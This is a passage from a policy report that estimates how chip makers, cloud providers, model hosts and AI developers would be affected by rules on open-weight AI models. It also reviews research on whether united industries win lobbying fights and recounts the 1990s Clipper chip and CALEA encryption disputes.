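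AMD also has ties to OpenAI, a closed developer. In October 2025 AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with chips using 6 gigawatts of power and gave it the right to acquire up to about a tenth of AMD's shares if both companies met certain targets. Rules that moved customers from local models to OpenAI might therefore reduce AMD's PC sales but increase its data-centre sales.

Server makers such as Dell have the clearest interest in on-site AI. A release licence would cut the supply of models that their customers can run, but a hosting ban would help them, because some customers who wanted a model covered by the ban would have to buy a machine to run it.

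### Clouds that sell both kinds of model

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to both open and closed models, charging by the token. In August 2026 Amazon agreed to add Nvidia's Nemotron models to Bedrock, its model service. None of the three publishes what it earns from open models alone.

The cloud companies' total business is so large that open models are unlikely to dominate it. On its August call, Nvidia put the industry's backlog, the signed contracts for cloud services not yet delivered, at more than $2 trillion. The five largest companies expected to spend nearly $800 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. Closed developers are among their biggest customers, and Anthropic was expanding through both Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds.

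These clouds can also keep many customers after a ban. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on a Chinese model that Amazon hosts. If the company moves to Claude on the same service, Amazon keeps the account but shares the income with Anthropic. Amazon loses the account only if the company moves to another provider, buys a server or gives up on the project.

Smaller hosts have fewer other sources of revenue. Together AI built its business mainly on open models, and its sales had passed $1 billion a year by August 2026. A ban on hosting any open model would eliminate most of those sales. A ban on Chinese models alone would do less damage if customers accepted American or European ones, but the scores for Nemotron and Kimi suggest that some customers would get lower quality.

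Nvidia shares some of this risk. It now guarantees some small cloud companies a minimum income on part of a data centre's capacity and takes a share of what they earn above that level. If a hosting ban emptied those data centres, Nvidia could lose future chip sales and have to pay for idle machines.

A device-level check would help every company that hosts models, because people who could no longer run a model on a laptop could rent the same model online.

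### Operating systems and on-device AI

The value of on-device AI to Microsoft, Apple and Google, as makers of operating systems, is the hardest to estimate because they rarely charge for it. A model that works without an internet connection makes a phone or laptop more attractive, and the company recovers the cost through device sales, software licences or app store purchases. The company also spends less on servers because the model runs on the customer's own chip and battery.

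Under a signature rule, all three would have to build the check, keep the list of approved models up to date and answer for mistakes. But they would also run, and perhaps control, the check that rival models must pass to reach their users. A company that approved its own small model on the first day and took months to approve a competitor's would gain from the rule even if it had opposed it.

Their other businesses give them different incentives. Apple earns most of its money from devices, so it has more to lose if buyers who want local models turn to Linux machines. Microsoft could make up for some lost Windows sales through its cloud business. Google gives away the Gemma models, but it sells access to its larger Gemini models online and would probably welcome some of the displaced users.

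### Closed, open and mixed developers

Cheaper Chinese models put pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices, according to The Decoder, so either company could gain from a rule that removed them. The size of the gain is uncertain because many users of cheap models would not pay for expensive ones. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios) reported in summer 2026 that business customers were still paying Anthropic premium prices, which suggests that free models had not yet done it much harm.

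Developers of open models, such as France's Mistral and the American start-ups Reflection and Arcee AI, have the most to lose from a release licence. They earn money by hosting their own models, adapting them for customers and supporting companies that run them on site. A licence that took six months to obtain would delay that work. Given the short lag between open and closed models, the weights might also be out of date when published. Investors might refuse to finance a developer that could not be sure of releasing its product.

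Google and Meta are harder to classify. Google publishes the weights of Gemma but keeps Gemini closed. Meta became known in AI for its downloadable Llama models, and Tom's Hardware counts it among the developers that publish weights, but Nvidia's August call listed Meta's models with the leading closed ones. Google and Meta both earn most of their income from advertising and could afford a licence. OpenAI, though known for closed models, published two open-weight models in August 2025.

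### The estimates side by side

The table gives the likely effect of each rule, with the confidence in each estimate in brackets. It assumes that the release licence covers only new open-weight models and that download sites and hosts would refuse unlicensed foreign ones. If they accepted those models, the licence would mainly hurt American and European developers, whose customers could turn to Chinese models.

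| Layer | Main source of income | Release licence | Hosting ban | Device-level check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Data-centre chips | Small share of sales, but billions of dollars (medium) | Small loss, as some customers buy servers (low) | Very small loss (medium) |
| AMD and Intel | Chips for PCs and servers | Small loss (low) | Little change (low) | Small loss, mostly on costly PCs (low) |
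| Server and PC makers | Machines for businesses and homes | Moderate loss on AI servers (low) | Gain (medium) | Small loss on PCs (low) |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google as clouds | Renting computers and selling access to models | Small loss (medium) | Small loss (medium) | Small gain (medium) |
| Smaller hosts | Running open models for customers | Large loss that grows as old models date (medium) | Loss of most of the business (high) | Small gain (medium) |
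| Operating-system makers | Devices, licences and app stores | Little change (medium) | Little change (medium) | New costs, but control over approvals (low) |
| Closed developers | Subscriptions and paid access | Gain (medium) | Gain (medium) | Small gain (low) |
| Open developers | Hosting, support and custom work | Large loss (high) | Moderate to large loss (medium) | Small loss (low) |
| Google and Meta as developers | Advertising, with models as a sideline | Unclear (low) | Unclear (low) | Unclear (low) |

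If these estimates are roughly right, the release licence would face the broadest opposition, because it would hurt hardware makers, hosts and open developers. The hosting ban would set server makers against cloud companies. A device-level check would upset PC makers and local users, while cloud companies would have a small reason to favour it.

The smaller hosts and open developers have the largest proportional losses and are also among the poorest companies. Nvidia's proportional loss is small, but its dollar loss could be the largest. In Grossman and Helpman's model, what a company offers the government depends on the dollars at stake, so Nvidia would be the most important opponent of the licence even though it could easily survive it.

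### Companies with money on both sides

Many of these companies own parts of one another. Amazon hosts open models, and by November 2024 it had also committed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic, which makes Claude. If a hosting ban sent customers to Claude, Amazon would lose some income from open models, but it would sell more access to Claude and its stake in Anthropic would gain value. Amazon's cloud managers might oppose the ban while its investment managers welcomed it.

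Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. It also sells open models in its cloud, owns the download site GitHub and makes Windows, so all three test rules would affect it directly. Vipra and Korinek found that Google competes with Anthropic and has invested in it. Google's TPU chips also compete with Nvidia's.

Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI labs, including OpenAI. That is more than twice the combined value of its Hugging Face purchase and Poolside investment. It has also promised to support some labs' borrowing, and it expects labs that rely on its finances to provide roughly a quarter of its business in its next fiscal year. Its shareholdings alone might well lead it to support rules that favour closed developers. Its campaign for open models makes more sense as an attempt to avoid depending on a few very large buyers, several of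 which design their own chips.

Such ties make it difficult to predict from a list of company names which side each company will take. A company's position can depend on which of its divisions writes its policy, and its published accounts do not show that.

### Intentions, beliefs and lobbying

The exposure estimates partly match what companies did in July 2026, when Nvidia and 24 others signed a letter against restrictions on open weights. None of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, which fits the table well. But OpenAI and Google signed soon afterwards and Anthropic did not, whereas the table would have put OpenAI on Anthropic's side.

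A signature may not reflect what a company tells officials in private. The Decoder cites a *New York Times* report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly denied that the company had ever called for a ban on open models. He called less capable ones "a public good" and argued that barring American companies from using Chinese ones would do little to stop hostile governments.

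A large stake also does not guarantee influence. Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Jensen Huang had resigned (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Days later the company raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70% to about 75%, so its commercial interest in AI policy was as large as ever. But Huang had been the public face of the campaign for open weights, and his first X post was about the letter (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). Colette Kress, the finance chief who became interim chief executive, may not have the same access to politicians.

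Exposure figures are even weaker evidence of what executives believe. Defenders of the closed developers reply that some of them held their safety views before they had a business to protect. In 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on accidents in AI systems. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, more than a year before it began to sell access to its models.

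The dates make it unlikely that these views began as a commercial strategy, but a company can keep a belief it already held because the belief is profitable. Anthropic has proposed a regulator, modelled on the US aviation authority, that would screen advanced models before release. Screening would delay Anthropic's own products, which makes the proposal look sincere. But it might be a far greater obstacle for an open developer that cannot monitor its users.

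The same doubt applies to companies on the other side. Hugging Face supported open models for years before Nvidia offered to buy it, and its whole business depended on them. A better test would be a company that kept its position after its commercial interest reversed. Meta may become one if its best models stay closed and it still opposes limits on open ones.

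## Statistical studies of whether united industries win

Company accounts help predict which side a firm will take in a dispute, but not whether that side will win. To study who wins, political scientists have collected records of hundreds of past disputes, mostly in the United States. The usual expectation is that a group needs both resources and unity to be powerful. *Power without Efficacy* (Mizruchi 2007) traces this idea to a 1958 essay by Robert Dahl. A technology industry that agreed on a rule would have both. But few of the recorded disputes concern technology, so they are evidence about industries in general.

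### Ninety-eight disputes in Washington

Because famous lobbying fights are a poor guide to ordinary ones, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, with more active organisations more likely to be chosen. They asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, ranging from trade relations with China to social workers' fees for treating nursing-home patients. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

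The researchers treated everyone who wanted the same outcome as one side, even if they never worked together, and compared the sides' money, staff, members and political allies. The side with more of a given resource won between 45% and 56% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful campaigns.

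Money made so little difference partly because rich and poor groups worked together. Large companies recruited charities and consumer groups, which supplied members and a sympathetic public image. Well-funded campaigns also tended to attract well-funded opposition, so most sides faced opponents with similar resources.

Whether a side was defending existing policy mattered more. After four years, 58 of the 98 policies had not changed at all, 13 had changed slightly and 27 had changed substantially. *Does Money Buy Power* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes a campaign by telephone companies to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups backed the repeal, nobody organised against it, and the House of Representatives passed it in May 2000 with only two votes against. The bill died in the Senate, where leaders had other priorities.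 The companies got part of what they wanted six years later, after court rulings. The case is a clear counterexample to the strong form of the claim, that a rule should pass if the industry unites behind it.

Resources did help when one side had far more than the other, but this happened in only 19 cases. Among sides with such an advantage, defenders of existing policy won six of seven cases and challengers won five of twelve. The researchers also estimated each side's chance of success after two years, holding other factors constant. "Low" and "high" in the table mean the 20th and 80th percentiles.

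| Change in circumstances | Chance that defenders keep the policy | Chance that challengers change it |
|---|---|---|
| Resources compared with rivals rise from low to high | 76% to 94% | 17% to 32% |
| The president's administration joins the other side | 88% to 29% | 24% to 6% |

An industry fighting a new licence for open-weight models would have the advantage of defending existing policy. But if the president supported the licence, that would probably hurt the industry more than a large budget would help it. The estimate for defenders is based on only twelve issues in which the administration was pushing for change, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

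A dispute over workplace injuries shows the same effect. After the November 2000 election, the Clinton administration issued broad rules to protect workers in physically demanding jobs, despite furious opposition from business. Congress revoked them soon after George W. Bush took office. Business had opposed the rules throughout, but control of the White House had changed.

The study's finding that the richer side wins about half the time leaves out 17 issues with no active conflict, because there was no rival side to compare, and eight in which organised groups faced only government officials. An industry might do best in these cases. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues, three of whom worked on the larger study, accept that business can get what it wants when nobody opposes it or when its opponents cannot contest every issue.

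Most issues in the sample also involved Congress, so it probably includes too few that agencies or courts handled alone. This makes it a weaker guide to export controls, which the Commerce Department can issue by letter. Finally, companies that won a favourable law decades earlier count only as defenders of existing policy. The authors acknowledge that existing policies may reflect past lobbying.

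### When business is united

Companies were on opposing sides of most of the 98 issues. *American Business and Political Power* (Smith, 2000) examines what happens when they agree. To identify agreement, Smith used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include large and small firms from many industries. The Chamber can take a strong position only when it will not alienate a large part of its membership, so its positions are a reasonable sign of unity. According to *American Affairs*, the Chamber took a position on well over two thousand of the issues Smith examined.

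Smith found that business lost in Congress unless the public was on its side. In a review of Smith's book, Wilson (2001) states the result more bluntly, writing that companies are likely to lose when they unite and more likely to win when they do not.

The result arises because the issues that unite companies are unusual, not because unity makes companies weaker. A tax rate, an air pollution limit or a change in product liability law affects firms in almost every industry, so they agree about it. It affects workers and consumers just as widely, so unions and campaign groups organise too. Journalists report the argument, voters learn where their representatives stand, and representatives who want to be re-elected have a reason to listen to voters.

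The most serious objection to the strong form of the claim is Smith's finding that outcomes for united businesses change with public opinion. If alignment decided outcomes, they would win whether or not the public agreed with them, and P(outcome | united, X) would be the same for every X.

Smith compared different issues, so the results don't rule out the weaker claim that business does better on a given issue if it is united than if it is divided. The comparison also makes divided business look more successful than it is, because when companies are on both sides, some of them win whatever happens.

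Baumgartner's team recorded a few direct contests between business and other groups. Business won nine of eleven disputes against unions, and nine of sixteen against citizens' groups allied with unions or professional associations. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the outcome depends on who the opponents are as well as on how united the companies are.

Smith still thought business might have too much power, because companies face no serious opposition on many technical issues that together matter a great deal, and because they can change public opinion itself. Smith linked changes in the public mood to the growing prominence of business-funded think tanks from the 1970s.

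Wilson admires Smith's book but doubts that its statistics can support all of its conclusions. For example, Smith found no sign that policy shifts towards business when the economy is weak, and treated this as evidence against Lindblom's theory that governments defer to companies because they need investment. Wilson observes that it is risky to rely on the absence of a statistical relationship when public opinion and "pro-business" policy are both hard to measure. Wilson adds that think tanks and public opinion might move together without either affecting the other.

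Smith's result applies most directly to issues that unite business as a whole. A licence for open-weight models would mainly concern technology companies, and many voters might never hear of it. In that case, Smith's worry about unopposed technical issues might be a better guide than the main finding, at least until a scare drew attention to it.

### Proposals that never reach a vote

The best reply to Smith is that companies often win before an issue reaches a vote. Pierson (2015), in *Goodbye to Pluralism?*, says that Smith studied "the iceberg's tip". Politicians and campaigners usually push an issue onto the agenda only when they think they have a reasonable chance of winning. Open disputes are therefore mostly between fairly evenly matched sides, and researchers should expect to find no clear winner across them. Pierson makes the same objection to the study of 98 issues.

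Pierson describes two ways powerful groups can keep an issue out of public view. One is agenda control, as when legislative leaders refuse to schedule a bill that would divide their party. The other is anticipated reaction, in which the weaker side doesn't contest the issue because a fight would be expensive and it expects to lose.

Suppose AI companies unite against 100 possible rules. Eighty never become bills because their likely sponsors expect to lose. The other 20 reach a vote after public pressure, and the companies defeat eight. A researcher who counted only votes would find that the companies won 40% of the time, although they avoided 88 of the 100 rules.

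It is hard to find out why the 80 ideas did not advance. Some may have been unpopular or badly designed, and others may have lacked an enthusiastic sponsor. If all 80 would have failed even without industry influence, the 40% figure is the fairer measure. Pierson reports that critics of this argument raised the same problem decades ago, objecting that nobody can study what they cannot see.

Baumgartner's team partly avoided the problem by sampling the issues lobbyists were working on, including some that never came near a vote. More than 40% of the sides reported lack of attention as an obstacle, which suggests that many proposals fail even without a powerful opponent. But the sample still excludes ideas that no lobbyist worked on because everyone considered them hopeless.

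Early drafts, meeting records and interviews with officials who abandoned a proposal would give more direct evidence. In a 2012 article on what lawyers call *ex parte* contacts, the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee studied lobbying before federal agencies publish a draft rule and found signs that it can keep a proposal off an agency's agenda.

Lobbying spending has also shifted further toward business since Smith and Baumgartner's team collected their data. Pierson cites calculations by Lee Drutman that corporations and trade associations spent 22 times as much on lobbying as unions and groups representing broad public interests in 1998, and 34 times as much by the time Pierson gave the lecture. If opponents can now afford to contest fewer issues, business may more often go unopposed.

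### Whose opinion counts

Smith's argument depends on politicians following the public. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page asked which part of the public politicians follow. They took 1,779 national survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed policy change, and checked whether the government had made the change within four years. They then compared these outcomes with the views of middle-income people, the views of people richer than 90% of the population, and the positions of major interest groups.

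Gilens and Page estimated the effects of middle-income people's views, affluent people's views and interest groups together. Middle-income people's views had almost no separate effect (0.03), compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. A policy change had about an 18% chance of adoption if a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about 45% if four-fifths did. Business groups had a larger effect than mass-membership groups. These results support the weak form of the claim, because organised groups seem to matter even after allowing for public opinion.

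Critics replied that the middle class and the affluent usually want the same thing, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Omar Bashir used simulated data to argue that the method could badly underestimate the influence of ordinary citizens. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the two groups disagreed on only about a tenth of the questions. On those, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. The whole model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so most of the reasons for policy change were not in it.

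The sample covers only issues that pollsters thought worth asking about. According to a reply to Gilens in Boston Review, most organisations in Washington work on narrow questions that never appear in surveys. An agency's definition of "open-weight model" would be one of these.

### Agency rules and European laws

Agencies settle many narrow policy questions. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments from 1994 to 2001. They compared each draft rule with the final version to see whether the agency had moved toward what commenters wanted. Agencies appeared to change their rules to suit business commenters but not others.

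In a 2012 article on groups that lobby agencies together, David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee found that larger coalitions and those with a consistent message were more likely to see the changes they had asked for. This is some of the best evidence that unity itself is useful. It does not show that a coalition can stop a rule altogether, since groups usually comment after an agency has decided to propose one.

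Newer work suggests that businesses have less influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) summarises Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no related change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, which Love interprets as a way of preparing for a court challenge. How often an agency mentions a company is therefore a poor measure of that company's influence.

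Business can also lose when officials start the process by proposing stricter rules. In a 2015 article subtitled *When (and Why) Does Business Lose?*, Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall studied 70 European Union legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010, comparing what interest groups wanted with what the final laws contained. They found that business was less successful than citizens' groups. Companies were often defending existing policy against a European Commission and Parliament that both wanted to change it. Business did better when there was little conflict and the Parliament had a smaller role.

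Based on the American studies, we would expect the defenders of existing policy to win. In the EU, the Commission drafts the laws, so a proposal starts with strong official support. But the drafts may already include concessions to industry, and the Commission may never publish drafts that industry would have fought. The data would not include these earlier wins, so the European study has the same problem with early blocking as Smith's.

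### Splits within an industry

Researchers doing these studies all need a way to decide which companies belong together. Mizruchi argues that individual American companies gained power after the 1970s while the business community lost its ability to act as a group. Domhoff (2015), in *Is the Corporate Elite Fractured, or is there Continuing Corporate Dominance*, contrasts this view with the rival view that corporate leaders are still united on their main goals.

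Even a single industry may be divided. In *Political Cleavages within Industry* (2017), In Song Kim showed that much of the variation in American tariffs occurs between products within the same industry. Kim linked the lobbying reports of all publicly traded American manufacturers to tariff data and found that productive exporters were more likely to lobby for lower tariffs, especially when competitors could not easily copy their products.

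The reason is related to Olson's free-rider problem. If ten companies make identical steel bolts, a company that pays for a campaign to lower tariffs shares the benefit with the other nine. A company with a distinctive product keeps most of the benefit, so it has a reason to lobby alone. Kim also found lower tariffs on distinctive products, although this does not prove that the lobbying lowered them.

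By the same logic, Nvidia, whose chips have few close substitutes, might campaign for a rule without waiting for other chip makers. A study that treated chip makers as a single bloc could miss this. But rules on AI models are broader than tariffs on individual products, so other companies would often share the benefit.

How the affected industry is defined can decide whether a case counts against the strong form. At the end of the Clinton administration, the Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted sulphur in petrol by 90%. Refiners fought the rule, and some small ones in the western states expected to go bankrupt. If the affected industry is refining alone, it opposed the rule and lost. But carmakers supported the limit along with environmentalists, so an industry defined to include carmakers was split.

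### What correlation cannot settle

Most of these studies compare lobbying with outcomes, but companies choose when to lobby. Baumgartner and colleagues found that groups devote resources to an issue according to their chance of success and what their rivals are doing. The comparison can therefore make lobbying look much weaker or stronger than it is.

Lobbying looks less effective than it is when companies concentrate on threats. Suppose that, without lobbying, a mild bill has a 20% chance of passing and a dangerous one has a 70% chance. Companies ignore the mild bills and lobby against the dangerous ones, cutting their chance to 50%. A researcher would find that 50% of the bills companies fought became law, compared with 20% of those they ignored. Lobbying would seem useless, even though it had stopped two in every ten dangerous bills.

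Lobbying looks more effective than it is when companies choose issues they were already going to win, such as a popular bill they endorse late. Causation can also run backwards, as when a company gives money to a politician because the politician already agrees with it.

An experiment can avoid these problems because the researchers assign the treatment at random. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran one with a political organisation, published in 2016 as *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. The organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters who had given money to campaigns. It told some offices that the visitors were donors and others only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

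This is strong evidence that donations help people get meetings, but not that the meetings change policy. Kalla and Broockman did not measure how members voted afterwards. A member might meet donors to thank them, or to discuss a bill they already supported. Pierson notes that earlier research found donations and lobbying had little effect on votes, but found some sign that they lead legislators to work harder on causes those legislators already favour. If so, access could matter to AI companies, because a bill on open-weight models needs someone willing to spend time on it.

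### Studies of AI policy

There is much less evidence about AI itself. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasized some goals.

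Of the 17 experts interviewed, 15 said that companies exert influence by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, 10 influence over academic research, and 9 control of information. Pierson's argument would predict agenda-setting, but the interviews recorded what experts believe and could not show how often companies succeed. A different group of 17 might also have given different answers.

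Tran's team examined one of these channels, the evidence companies give to regulators. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal requests for comment about AI, removed short, duplicate and mass-produced submissions, and analysed the remaining 2,664. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

Businesses cited less evidence than any other kind of organisation. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, which may mean companies leave the legal arguments to their associations.

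Companies therefore do not seem to be overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, at least in public comments. The study cannot show whether they get what they want, since many of the requests had not led to a rule. Companies can also make their case in other ways, such as private meetings and testimony to Congress.

Lobbying reports are the other main public record. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. Nvidia's spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to several million dollars in 2025. Full-year totals for 2026 will not be available until companies file their last quarterly reports in January 2027.

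These sums are small beside what the companies have at stake. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion a quarter in October 2026, so a release licence that took 3% of it would cost the company nearly $14 billion a year. Political scientists have long puzzled over such gaps. Pierson cites a paper in which Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues asked why there was so little money in American politics. They concluded that donors have trouble acting together and that money makes little difference to election results.

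The totals also cover every subject a company lobbies on, from tax to immigration, and leave out state lobbying. Federal reports list the bills and subjects but do not divide the spending among them, so outsiders cannot tell how much Nvidia spent lobbying on open-weight models and how much on chip exports to China.

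## Case history: encryption in the 1990s

The American dispute over encryption in the 1990s shows how one proposal can change as companies line up for or against it, which statistical comparisons of hundreds of disputes cannot show. The government wanted to keep its ability to read private messages, while computer companies wanted to sell strong encryption around the world. Encryption software was as easy to copy as model weights are now, and defenders of open-weight models often cite the dispute as a precedent.

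Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) give the fullest short account of the dispute in *Doomed to Repeat History*. They worked for the Open Technology Institute, which campaigns for strong encryption, so they tell the story from the winning side. Congressional committee reports set out the government's case as well.

### Keys and copies of keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An eavesdropper can try them all, but long keys make this slow. A machine that tested a billion keys a second would try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes and every 56-bit key in a little over two years, but would need about 10^22 years for 128-bit keys. A thousand such machines would finish the 56-bit keys in 20 hours, but the 128-bit keys would still be out of reach. So an agency with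 a large budget could accept the use of 56-bit encryption, which it could break, but not 128-bit encryption.

Governments and armies had most of the good encryption until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman showed how two strangers could communicate in secret. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps a second, private key that unscrambles it. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let individuals encrypt their files and e-mail.

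The government responded with key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the encryption key and gives it to police who have legal authority. Officials later called similar schemes "key recovery".

### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed Clipper, a microchip that would encrypt phone calls. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had chosen the chip's strong encryption method and kept it secret. Each chip would have its own key. The government would hold a copy in two halves, one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and one at the Treasury, and the two agencies would release them together for a lawful wiretap.

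Nobody was required to use the Clipper chip, but the government planned to buy so many devices containing it that private buyers would follow. It meant to use a procurement condition to shape the whole market. In 1994 the journalist Steven Levy asked whether the scheme was really voluntary if the government put obstacles in the way of Clipper's competitors.

Computer makers would have to buy the chip from a single supplier, their existing products might not work with it, and they suspected that the government would later make it compulsory. Foreign customers had little reason to buy equipment to which the US government held the keys. In May 1993, 26 of the largest computer companies, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, criticised the plan's economics through their trade association. Diffie, who with Susan Landau later wrote a history of the dispute, told Congress that the plan could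 damage business security and civil rights without helping the police.

The public mostly agreed with the companies. Only two of the 320 comments the government received were favourable. More than 50,000 people signed an electronic petition against the Clipper chip, and in a CNN/Time poll in March 1994, 80% of Americans opposed it.

AT&T had interests on both sides. It had agreed to put Clipper in a new secure phone, but it also belonged to the computer makers' association and to a coalition that sent President Clinton a letter of concern. In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a serious flaw in Clipper. Each call carried a block of data that officials needed to find the key, and a caller could get round it by trial and error. The call would still be strongly encrypted, but the police could not decrypt it.

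The government adopted Clipper as a federal standard in February 1994 despite opposition from most of the computer industry. The standard failed because hardly anyone outside government wanted phones with the chip. In January 1995 an analyst quoted in the *Wall Street Journal* called the chip "dead". When a rule relies on voluntary purchases, companies and customers can defeat it without the support of any politician.

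### The 1994 wiretap law

While Clipper was failing, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) won passage of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). New digital and mobile networks were making telephones harder to tap, and the bureau wanted phone companies to design their systems so that police could still listen.

The House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), its report on the bill, cites 183 cases collected by the FBI in which new technology had hindered a wiretap or similar order, 54 of them because a mobile network could not handle enough taps at once. The FBI gave Congress the details on condition that they stayed private, so outsiders could not check them. But investigators from Congress's General Accounting Office also found real difficulties, and by August 1994 the telephone industry's chief spokesman accepted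 that police would probably lose some of their ability to tap new services.

Earlier drafts had covered every provider of electronic communications, which the committee took to mean every business and institution in the country. They would also have barred companies from introducing any service that police could not tap. The 1994 bill changed both points and several others:

- It applied only to telecommunications carriers. E-mail, online services and internet providers were exempt, and the committee named Lotus Notes and Microsoft Exchange Server as examples of exempt products.
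- It authorised $500 million to adapt old equipment. If the government did not pay, the equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it.
- It gave carriers four years to comply, with a possible two-year extension, and let industry bodies write the technical standards.
- It did not require carriers to unscramble a customer's messages unless they had supplied the encryption and held the means to undo it.

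The committee also stated that the bill did not deal with Clipper, which kept that more controversial proposal out of the debate. Carriers that defied a court order to comply still faced fines of up to $10,000 a day.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had strongly opposed the original bill. It took part in the negotiations, won stronger privacy protections and supported the revised bill, according to *The Digital Telephony Act (CALEA)*, a course page from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) remained opposed. The House committee approved the bill by voice vote on 29 September, and EFF (1994) reported its final passage on 7 October. It became law on 25 October.

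Congress did not approve the $500 million until 1996. The exemption for online services also narrowed later. The act let the Federal Communications Commission treat a service as a carrier if it replaced much of the local telephone system, and in 2005 the commission extended the act to broadband and many internet phone services.

### Why one proposal failed and the other passed

Clipper and CALEA came from the same administration in the same two years, and both aimed to preserve lawful wiretapping. But they treated the companies they affected differently.

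| | Clipper chip | CALEA |
|---|---|---|
| Companies affected | Makers of phones, computers and software | Telephone carriers and their suppliers |
| Who would pay | Buyers of the devices | Government for old equipment, carriers for most new equipment |
| Who controlled the design | NSA, in secret | Industry standards bodies |
| Position of companies | Mostly opposed | Carriers accepted a need, online services exempt |
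| Civil-liberties groups | Opposed | Split |
| Result | A federal standard with few private buyers | A law with fines |

This supports the weak form of the claim, that companies' alignment affects a rule's odds of passing and its contents. It also fits Grossman and Helpman's model, which predicts that exemptions go to the opponents with the most to lose. Congress paid the carriers and left software and online companies out of the rule. The final rule was weaker than the earlier drafts but kept the central duty and the penalty.

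CALEA's early drafts, which had the same purpose, are an even closer comparison. The broad drafts never became law, while the narrow bill passed within three months of its introduction. The companies' position changed because lawmakers changed the text. The companies' alignment was therefore partly a result of what Congress did, and counting it as an independent cause would overstate their power.

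Other differences between Clipper and CALEA could explain their different outcomes. The FBI's director presented CALEA as a way to keep the access police already had, whereas Clipper would have given the government a copy of every user's key in advance. Independent investigators confirmed the problem CALEA addressed, while an independent researcher exposed a flaw in Clipper. EFF also changed sides during the same negotiations that produced the payments and exemptions, so the influence of campaigners cannot be separated from that of companies.

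### Export limits and an offer to trade

The government also controlled encryption through export rules. Until late 1996 it classed encryption products as munitions and usually refused licences for software with keys longer than 40 bits. Companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Lotus had to make a weaker version for foreign customers or remove the encryption. Smaller companies often could not afford to make two versions, so their American customers got the weak one too, although no law limited the encryption Americans could use within the country.

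After Clipper, officials offered to let companies export software with keys of up to 64 bits if government-certified private agents held copies of the keys, an arrangement called key escrow. Opponents called successive versions of the plan "Clipper II" and "Clipper III". The plan needed other countries to join, since foreign buyers could otherwise choose products without key escrow. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development declined to recommend key escrow, and the European Commission rejected the American proposals.

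The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had published its own study in 1996. It recommended that no law should stop anyone making, selling or using any form of encryption within the United States. The council argued that a ban on encryption without escrow would be easy to evade and would almost certainly raise free-speech problems. It also concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without seeing classified material, which weakened the officials' claim that critics would agree with them if they knew the secrets.

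Vice President Al Gore announced a partial retreat on 1 October 1996. The Commerce Department would take over control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department, and for two years from January 1997, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery. The administration admitted in its talking points that this "poses risks to public safety and national security", but it accepted those risks for a limited time because it hoped for a worldwide key recovery system in return.

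### The SAFE bill in five committees

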